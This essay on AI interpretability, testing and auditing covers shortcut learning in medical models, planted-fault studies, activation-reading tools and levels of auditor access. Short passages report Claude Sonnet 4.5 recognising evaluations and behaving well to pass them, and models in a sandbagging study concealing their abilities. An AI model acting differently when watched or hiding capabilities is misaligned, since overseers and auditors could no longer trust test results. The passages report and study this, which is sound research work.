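In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan finds the concept of interpretability unclear and hard to implement, and observes that people mostly want it as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy, according to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes her as calling these the "fundamental goals". On this view, developers should pursue them directly, with whatever tools work best.

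A bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its model wrongly refuses people in different groups. The heart attack survey supports Krishnan's point, since separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well on an opaque model as on a readable one. But her argument doesn't show that interpretability is always a poor tool. A bank that finds a gap may still want to know which inputs cause it, and statistics about groups won't satisfy a customer who wants a reason for her refusal.

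### What adequate testing involves

Organ transplantation is a demanding case because decisions are urgent and often irreversible. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position on what AI studies should report. Reporting the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, is not enough.

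Studies should also report calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of transplants in one group and 20% in another will fail, but only 5% and 10% actually do. The model still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUC is the same as it would be with the correct figures. But a surgeon who turns down any organ with a predicted risk above 15% would reject organs whose real risk is 10%.

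Results by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose a minority group makes up a tenth of patients, and a model is right for 77% of them and 97% of everyone else. The model is right for 95% of patients overall, but its error rate for the minority is 23%, almost eight times the 3% rate for everyone else.

Kourounis and colleagues also want researchers to validate models externally, by testing them on patients from outside the development data, and to report how they handled missing data. Where feasible, they want prospective studies, which follow new patients instead of relying on old records. These studies are expensive and may still not fully reflect ordinary practice.

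Testing has to continue after hospitals start using the model. European regulators approve medical AI as "locked" models, which stay the same until the developer releases an update. Even a locked model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change, a problem known as drift. Kourounis and colleagues suggest using registries of transplant outcomes to detect drift. Models that keep learning in use are harder to regulate because their trial results apply to an earlier version. The rules for these models are still incomplete.

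These tests require information about who the training patients were, what data were missing and how the developer ran the tests, but they don't require anyone to interpret the network's weights. Testing can therefore replace interpretability only if the developer discloses this information.

### An opaque step in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder examine how other checks can make up for an opaque step in research. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual one the size of the Earth. Its coverage has large gaps, so many different images fit the same data. Researchers use several imaging algorithms and trust only the features that don't depend on which one they use. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, they consistently get a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it vary with the algorithm, so researchers don't trust them.

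The analysis is slow. An image from observations made in 2018 appeared only in 2024. Neural networks could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting them:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the network in a domain that other methods have already explored.
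4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough to monitor the same black holes at the same resolution. In new cases, where there is no established result to test against, the fourth has to replace the third.

A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope shows how this can work. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a neural-network classifier. The classifier then picked out 2,487 new trails, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701. Almost a third of its finds did not pass the check, so the reliability of the final list depends on the human checkers as well as the classifier. Checking those finds can't reveal how many trails the classifier missed, which researchers can only measure using images that people have searched independently.

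PRIMO, a machine-learning method for imaging black holes, fails the conditions when it adds detail finer than the telescope can resolve. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations and produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the earlier one. The finest detail comes from patterns in the simulations, and no independent method can confirm it. PRIMO also uses an estimate of the black hole's mass that comes partly from earlier analysis of the same data, so the new image's agreement with the earlier one is weaker evidence than it seems.

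Interpretability would not solve this problem. PRIMO is not a deep neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder consider its algorithm relatively transparent. They are concerned about the simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation matches all eleven observational constraints, and researchers can't tell which assumptions cause the mismatch.

The black hole case is encouraging for the testing view, but it is hard to repeat elsewhere. Doboszewski and Elder point out that mistakes in astronomy are unlikely to seriously harm anyone, and that people may have a right to know the reasons for a court's decision. A bank would also struggle to find an independent way to check its model. It could compare the model's decisions with those of another model or its loan officers, but if they all learned from the same past loans, they might share the same errors.

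### When conditions change

A model that passes its tests can still fail on data from a different source. In cosmology, researchers trained a network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single simulated galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Doboszewski and Elder note that the network's opacity made it hard for the researchers to find out why.

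Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may keep models from working in new settings or keep doctors from making good decisions with them. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, Grote also questions the comparison between models and drugs. Researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a trial to ordinary patients, but a model may do badly in another hospital in the same city. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the photographs impossible to grade.

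Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures result from the quality of the model and its training data, and that a plausible explanation would not prevent them. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This comparison works for age or ethnicity, but it would not have revealed the lighting problem, which the hospital could find only by testing the system on its own photographs.

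Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments successfully in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' judgement. The American results were not enough to establish that it would be reliable elsewhere, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong. The remedy is to test in each new place and keep monitoring, which works well if outcomes are known quickly. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, so its model could make bad decisions throughout a recession before the bank finds out.

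### Rare failures and missing aims

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases will probably not appear in a trial with 1,000 patients. Durán's standard for a reliable algorithm, that it is right most of the time, is too weak for a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A program could meet that standard by giving the right dose 99.9% of the time and ten times that dose in the remaining cases, and no hospital should use such a program.

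Reliabilists reply that an assessment should look at more than the success rate. Durán discusses Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, the error messages were cryptic, and there was no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose. An inspector could have noticed all these signs of unreliability without analysing the program. Therac-25 also ran on ordinary code that programmers could read, and readability alone did not prevent the overdoses. For the chemotherapy program, a separate device that blocks any dose above a safe maximum would prevent the worst errors, whatever their cause. Such a device works only against dangers that someone can specify in advance.

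Testing is also limited when people can't fully specify what they want from a system. According to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), this is when they need interpretability. The problem differs from uncertainty, which people can often measure. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to express fairness as a formula, and may not think to test for every bias. Systems that sort letters by postal code don't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as success.

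Krishnan would answer that we can test for each aim directly. That works only for aims somebody has thought of, whereas a person who reads a model may notice a problem no one was looking for. But people also miss problems when they read a model, especially a large one, and its results may clearly show a bias that they could not find by reading it.

Some aims should not be left to the model. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a higher risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. Both groups want to keep the baby safe, and the prediction can't settle which group is right. A system that ranks treatments by how long patients live is also a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma recommend that doctors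 present several suitable treatments with their risks and let the patient choose. They conclude that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief but is not enough to justify acting on it.

### Are people owed reasons?

A correct decision may still wrong someone if it comes without a reason. Some papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that doctors have to treat patients as people who can understand and discuss what affects them, and that explaining an upsetting diagnosis helps preserve their dignity. Others reply that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only what its risks and benefits are. Blackman and Veerapen add that by some estimates up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

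This reply is convincing for treatments that a patient can refuse, but less so when an institution decides against someone, as when a hospital gives an organ to another patient or a bank refuses a loan. A model's 95% accuracy may justify the bank's decision to use it, but it doesn't give the customer a reason for her own refusal that she could dispute. One paper in the review argues that fair allocation of scarce medical resources requires public reasons and a way to appeal. An opponent answers that institutions can provide both without explaining the tools they use.

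The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Supporters of explainability say a doctor who can't see the reasons for an output can't defend herself in court for following it, and may follow it anyway to avoid blame. Opponents say courts ask whether she acted with reasonable care, given everything she knew. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a doctor can at least see which facts about a patient a guideline tells her to consider.

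Blackman and Veerapen conclude that black boxes should not make medical decisions on their own, but that clinicians may use them as one source of evidence among others. The clinician can then give the patient reasons for the decision. This compromise is sensible if she weighs the other evidence. If she always follows the model, her reasons are rationalizations, and appealing to her is no better than the human review in which one German credit card applicant was refused a second time without explanation.

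### Can tests resemble use?

Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical argument. Let *A*(*m*) be the accuracy of a model *m*. Since explainable models are a subset of all models,

max *A*(*m*) over explainable models ≤ max *A*(*m*) over all models

The best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but a hospital can't choose a model on that basis. The two may be equally accurate, and nobody can search all possible models. More importantly, the hospital has to choose by test results, and the model with the best results may not be the most accurate in use. For example, the newsgroup classifier described earlier scored higher on the original test than the version without many of the misleading words, but lower on web pages.

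If tests closely resemble the conditions in which a model will be used, there is little reason to give up accuracy for interpretability, except where people are owed an explanation. If they don't, a high score is weak evidence that the model will work in use, and knowing what it relies on may be the only warning of failure. Blackman and Veerapen mention one safeguard, cross-validation, in which developers hold back some of their data for testing. It can catch a model that has memorised its training examples, but the held-back data come from the same source as the training data and share its peculiarities.

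How closely a test can match real use depends on the task. Astronomers can check new asteroid trails by eye. A lender learns whether the customers it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, though some of them would default. A hospital can't test a pneumonia model this way, because it would have to send home a random sample of pneumonia patients with asthma and record how many died.

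## Finding faults, and the case for looking inside the network

When a test reveals a failure, the developer has to find the cause and remove it. Programmers have a routine for this in ordinary software. Suppose a lender's program refuses people who can easily afford their loans. A programmer reproduces the fault with one applicant's form, follows the calculation line by line, and finds that the program divides annual income by 120 instead of 12 to get monthly income. She corrects the number, runs the form again, and repeats the program's other tests in case something else relied on the mistake.

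Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a fault in one response and not in the next, and the developer has to measure how often it occurs. A neural network also has no faulty line of code to find, because the rule behind the fault is spread over many weights that also affect other outputs. Developers usually repair the fault by training the network further on better examples, but this changes many weights at once and can spoil answers that were right, as in the small loan network.

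The same thing happens in much larger networks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour. They report that ordinary training damages the model's ability to reason at length before it answers, and that adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on everyday conversations prevented the damage. Developers can therefore limit side effects, but only in behaviour they think to protect.

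Retesting can also mislead. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the usual scores don't reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut when that shortcut also works on the test data.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a fault of this kind in a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

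The cause was a difference between the two sources of training data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of 0.861. If we pair each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't, the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, so the rule is right. In about 25%, both come from the same place, and the rule gets half credit for a tie:

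0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

The network evidently used this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each source separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. They also trained a second network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both places. Heat maps showed that this second network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a typical NIH X-ray, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

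To confirm the explanation, the team varied how common pneumonia was in the training data. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on their own X-rays and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on their own X-rays and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Making the shortcut more useful had improved the test result but made the network worse at detecting pneumonia.

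Nobody used this network on patients, but Zech and colleagues' figures show the problems it might have caused. When they set the threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so these results are imprecise, but a hospital that had planned for the lower rate would have had far more false alarms than it expected.

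Developers made a similar mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers.

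Testing a network on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so if more men than women were infected with COVID-19 in both the original and the new data, a network could use sex to help predict infection in both. Very few of the many COVID-19 models did well in real clinical tests, according to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. Some later chest X-ray systems add radiologists' eye movements to the training data, but *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* still lists reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern.

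### Planting faults to see whether people find them

Saliency maps helped in the COVID-19 case, but the researchers already knew from external data that something was wrong. Researchers test what explanations reveal without such a warning by planting a fault in a model and asking people to judge it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps from a range of attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, could help people find four kinds of fault. In the first, every training picture of a bird had a sky background and every picture of a dog had a bamboo background. In the others, 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label, some of the network's weights were reset to random values, or the network was given pictures unlike any it was trained on. The maps emphasised the background when the network relied on it. They were little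 help with wrong labels, because the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when the label was correct.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Many people can recognise dog breeds well enough to spot such errors, but a tester who can't read an X-ray could not check a model's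 predictions about one.

These participants saw the shortcut in the pictures, but a user may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

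Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed models on the same scale. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts.

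| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the concept test led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and the concept test still made people more doubtful than those who saw no explanation. The concept test is limited because someone has to think of a concept, such as stripes, before they can test for it.

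Measurements on hand and knee X-rays support the same conclusion. The maps usually highlighted a tag in the picture when the network relied on it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, so an engineer could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the network was faulty. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

Later work is less pessimistic about some methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare how well all kinds of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and concluded that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a similar shortcut, and a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored higher on its tests of faithfulness than the ordinary one. But even an accurate method fails if people look at the wrong cases. If a shortcut affects 1%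 of images and an engineer inspects 50 at random, the chance that she sees no affected images is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

Since 2025, researchers have run planted-fault tests on language models, for example by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking an AI agent to discover it. Tools that read the model's activations have helped in several of these tests, including some in the AuditBench collection.

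### The case for reading a network's internals

Those tools come from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain and describes them as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". Whether or not "thoughts" is the right word, activations can contain information that never appears in the output. A developer who could read the activations might find a fault that no one had thought to test for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this among the field's main strengths, along with the ability to change a model's internals directly.

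Few defenders of interpretability research now expect to understand a network completely. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in a 2025 interview that partial understanding would still be useful. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the argument as saying that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

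The simplest method is a probe. Researchers collect inputs that do and don't involve some concept, record the network's activations for each, fit a small model that predicts the concept from the activations, and test it on new inputs. The model is often a logistic regression, like the earlier rental model but with activations as inputs instead of facts about the applicant. Probes take so little compute that they can run all the time, but a successful one shows only that the information is present in the activations. In the second version of the loan network, one hidden unit responds to loans that appear only on the form, and the other to loans that appear only in the credit bureau's records. A probe could tell these cases apart perfectly, even though the network flags both in exactly the same way.

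A probe requires researchers to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being given a list. It is a second network that rebuilds each set of activations *h* from a few directions, which suits networks that use superposition:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction and each *f* is its strength, which can't be negative. In a common version, training minimises

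‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions. Researchers then collect the passages where a direction is strongest, and a person or a language model writes a label, such as "numbers ending in 91". The labels are guesses, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how such concepts lead to an output. They choose one response, find the concepts that were active, and use gradients to estimate how much each contributed to later concepts and to the answer. They keep the strongest links as a diagram, and can check a link by suppressing a concept and seeing whether the output changes. In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.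 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced the response in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found that a concept for numbers ending in 91 had been active since the model read the question, and that it outweighed the concept for 92 that came from the tool.

The same team's main contribution is a method that describes activations in sentences:

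1. A copy of the language model receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average has an error of 10 and the two copies have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. But the training does not require the descriptions to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The team found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs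 over several neighbouring words.

### Russian answers to English questions

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue for Russian in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

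Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples. This is close to finding a faulty line of code, because the developer can correct the examples and train the model again.

The descriptions may not have been necessary, though. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a short account of the behaviour, without access to activations, and asked for the five most likely causes. Both models had finished training before the Russian case was published. One included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. The activations added a reason to search the training data for this cause before the others.

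### Why some researchers have lowered their aims

In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can check against concrete tasks on current models.

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations, but it was never clear whether a smaller error helped anyone understand a model. Some results on practical tasks were disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody expected, but advises researchers who know what they are looking for to build a dataset for that purpose.

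The networks themselves also make this work difficult. When researchers disable one part, other parts may compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Current models work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, and tracing a single answer covers little of that. The team thinks its own efforts are better spent on work other than full reverse-engineering, but it doesn't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

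*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours whatever beats simpler methods on a task, whether or not it produces understanding. That risk is real, but a description of an activation can be fluent and false, and nobody can tell how often without tasks that have known answers.

### The CHIVE experiments

Karvonen and colleagues created such a task in August 2026. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds unexpected behaviour in language models and looks for its causes by editing prompts.

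One prompt given to Google's model Gemma 3 27B contained a short program whose function randomNum takes two values, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, multiplying and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the two values "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the model was evidently relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

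CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts. An AI model picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. An AI agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each case, and a separate judge assesses whether the results support the explanation. Each investigation costs about two dollars.

The researchers used the results to test three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, the description method from Anthropic, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It could consult one of the tools up to five times, but could not run the edit. This table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts:

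| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Descriptions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Allowing more consultations didn't help, and neither did having a newer model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

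The main reason seems to be that the tools show which concepts are present but rarely how one leads to another. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the researchers found only three cases (0.6%) where the descriptions included a statement that the edited feature caused the change. Weaker hints were common, but the agent could usually get the same information from the conversation.

A hint can also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent concluded that the default setting didn't matter. But when CHIVE changed the setting, the behaviour disappeared.

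This also helps explain why similar tools do well when researchers plant a fault. If someone trains a model to keep a secret word, that word may show up in the activations even though it isn't in the prompt, and an agent can look for this kind of anomaly. The cause of everyday behaviour is usually in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

The result has limits. The test covered only behaviours whose causes could be isolated by changing the prompt, and reading activations is least needed in those cases. The researchers excluded tools that alter a model's internals, because using them is close to running the experiment whose result the agent has to predict. They also did not test circuit tracing, which is designed to show how concepts affect each other. Some effects may be impossible to predict from a conversation and activations, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool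 would score. AI judges selected the clearest cases, but the conclusion was the same without this selection.

### Changing the input or changing the network

For a developer who can run the model, editing the input is usually the better way to find a cause, as with the changed surname on a loan application. The Twitch case shows that a plausible reading of activations can fail that test. The developer still needs an idea of what to change, but an AI agent can easily propose many. She also has to make sure that each edit changes only one thing. CHIVE's judge rejected about one edit in ten for changing several at once.

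Editing the input identifies what the model reacted to, but that may not be enough to repair the model. Renaming two values corrects Gemma's answer about one program, but Gemma remains just as likely to misread the next. No simple edit would have removed the cue from the pneumonia network's images, because most of the picture revealed which hospital it came from. Both models need to be fixed through training. The Russian example is more encouraging in this respect, because the investigation led to the faulty training data.

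Editing the input is also less useful when the model reacts to something that testers can't easily remove. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Writing tests that it would mistake for real use is very difficult. Anthropic's researchers instead compared the activations for a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

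The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and a sparse autoencoder did no better than simply comparing two prompts. They learned about the model by changing its activations, an approach similar to changing prompts in CHIVE. But it is harder to change activations without side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to show that removing the model's recognition of the test changed its behaviour, rather than some other effect of subtracting from the activations.

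## What an auditor can establish from outside and from inside

Anthropic's researchers could change Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations because the company owns the model. People who check a developer's claims from outside usually have much less access. A regulator, journalist or consultant may be able to send applications to a bank's credit model and read its answers, but not see the network or how the developer built it.

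Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. An internal auditor works for the organisation being audited, and an external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and charities, are neither its staff nor its contractors. Cen and Alur compare AI with the American car industry, where one federal agency checks that vehicles meet safety standards and another checks manufacturers' stated fuel economy.

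The criteria for an AI audit can be much narrower than what people care about. New York City requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools every year for unequal effects on different groups. A tool could pass that test and still reject good candidates from every group for absurd reasons.

Even with good criteria, opacity weakens an audit. An auditor of ordinary software can compare the program with its specification, a document describing what each part should do. If the specification defines monthly income as annual income divided by 12, she can look for the line of code that does this calculation. The developer of a neural network can specify a goal, such as predicting which borrowers will default, but not the steps, because training determines those. The auditor therefore has no such specification to compare the weights with, and can only check outputs in cases where she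 knows the right answer.

She also can't safely generalize from the cases she tested on a network. In ordinary code, she can read the line that divides by 12 and know that the calculation is right for every applicant. A network may in effect use a different formula for the next applicant, so a correct answer for one person doesn't guarantee a correct answer for another.

Neither problem matters if the auditor can test every possible input. The small loan network had only four possible inputs. A points table with twelve criteria and five levels for each allows 5¹² different applicants, about 244 million, and a computer could score them all without the auditor seeing the table. But a model that takes 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a language model accepts almost any text, so the auditor can test only a sample.

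### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a model fails in an unknown share *p* of cases, and the auditor tests *n* cases drawn at random from those it will face in use. The probability that she sees no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how bad the model could be despite a clean result, she looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

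The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A bank that makes a million decisions with this model might get none wrong, but the tests can't rule out 1,000 errors. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

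Common faults are easy to find this way. A fault that affects 1% of applicants has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 tests. A fault that one input in a million triggers is a different matter. The chance that it appears in 3,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%, so 997 out of 1,000 such audits would miss it. That hardly matters if the fault misprints a date. It matters a great deal if the fault multiplies a chemotherapy dose by ten, or if someone who learns the trigger can use it whenever they like.

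The bound holds only if the sample resembles the cases the model will handle in use and the auditor can recognise a failure. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did, even three million clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### What each form of access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Besides the three kinds defined earlier, they describe two intermediate ones.

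| Access | What the auditor can use | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the outputs | Run test sets and search for harmful outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each answer | Notice effects that do not change the final answer |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the network, but no copy of the weights | Almost everything that full access allows, with less risk of theft |
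| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training | Search efficiently for failures, study internals, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to data or decisions and choose better tests |

Grey-box access can matter even for a simple check. Suppose the auditor changes the surname on a loan application and the model accepts it both times. From the decisions alone, the surname appears to have no effect. But if she can see that the probability of acceptance fell from 90% to 51%, she knows that the surname matters and that the change would have led the model to reject a slightly weaker applicant.

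With white-box access she can use gradients. Suppose a credit model takes 100 numbers and she wants to know how quickly the score changes with each. Using outputs alone, she has to run the model once on the original application and once more for each altered number, 101 runs in all. With access to the weights, she can get all 100 rates from a single backward pass through the network. She can then move step by step towards inputs that cause failures, which makes her more likely to find a rare fault than random testing would. But because this search is not a random sample, she learns little about how many other faults remain, and if she finds none, she has no equivalent of even the weak 3/*n* bound that random testing gives.

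Further training can bring out what Casper and colleagues call dormant abilities, which a model has but doesn't normally show. This matters if customers will be able to train the model further themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which some models concealed what they could do. Checks on outputs were unreliable, probes did better but raised false alarms, and being able to train the models further helped most.

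Outside-the-box access can make the other methods unnecessary. An auditor with the pneumonia detector's training records could have seen that pneumonia was much more common in X-rays from one source than in those from the other, and suspected a shortcut before running the network.

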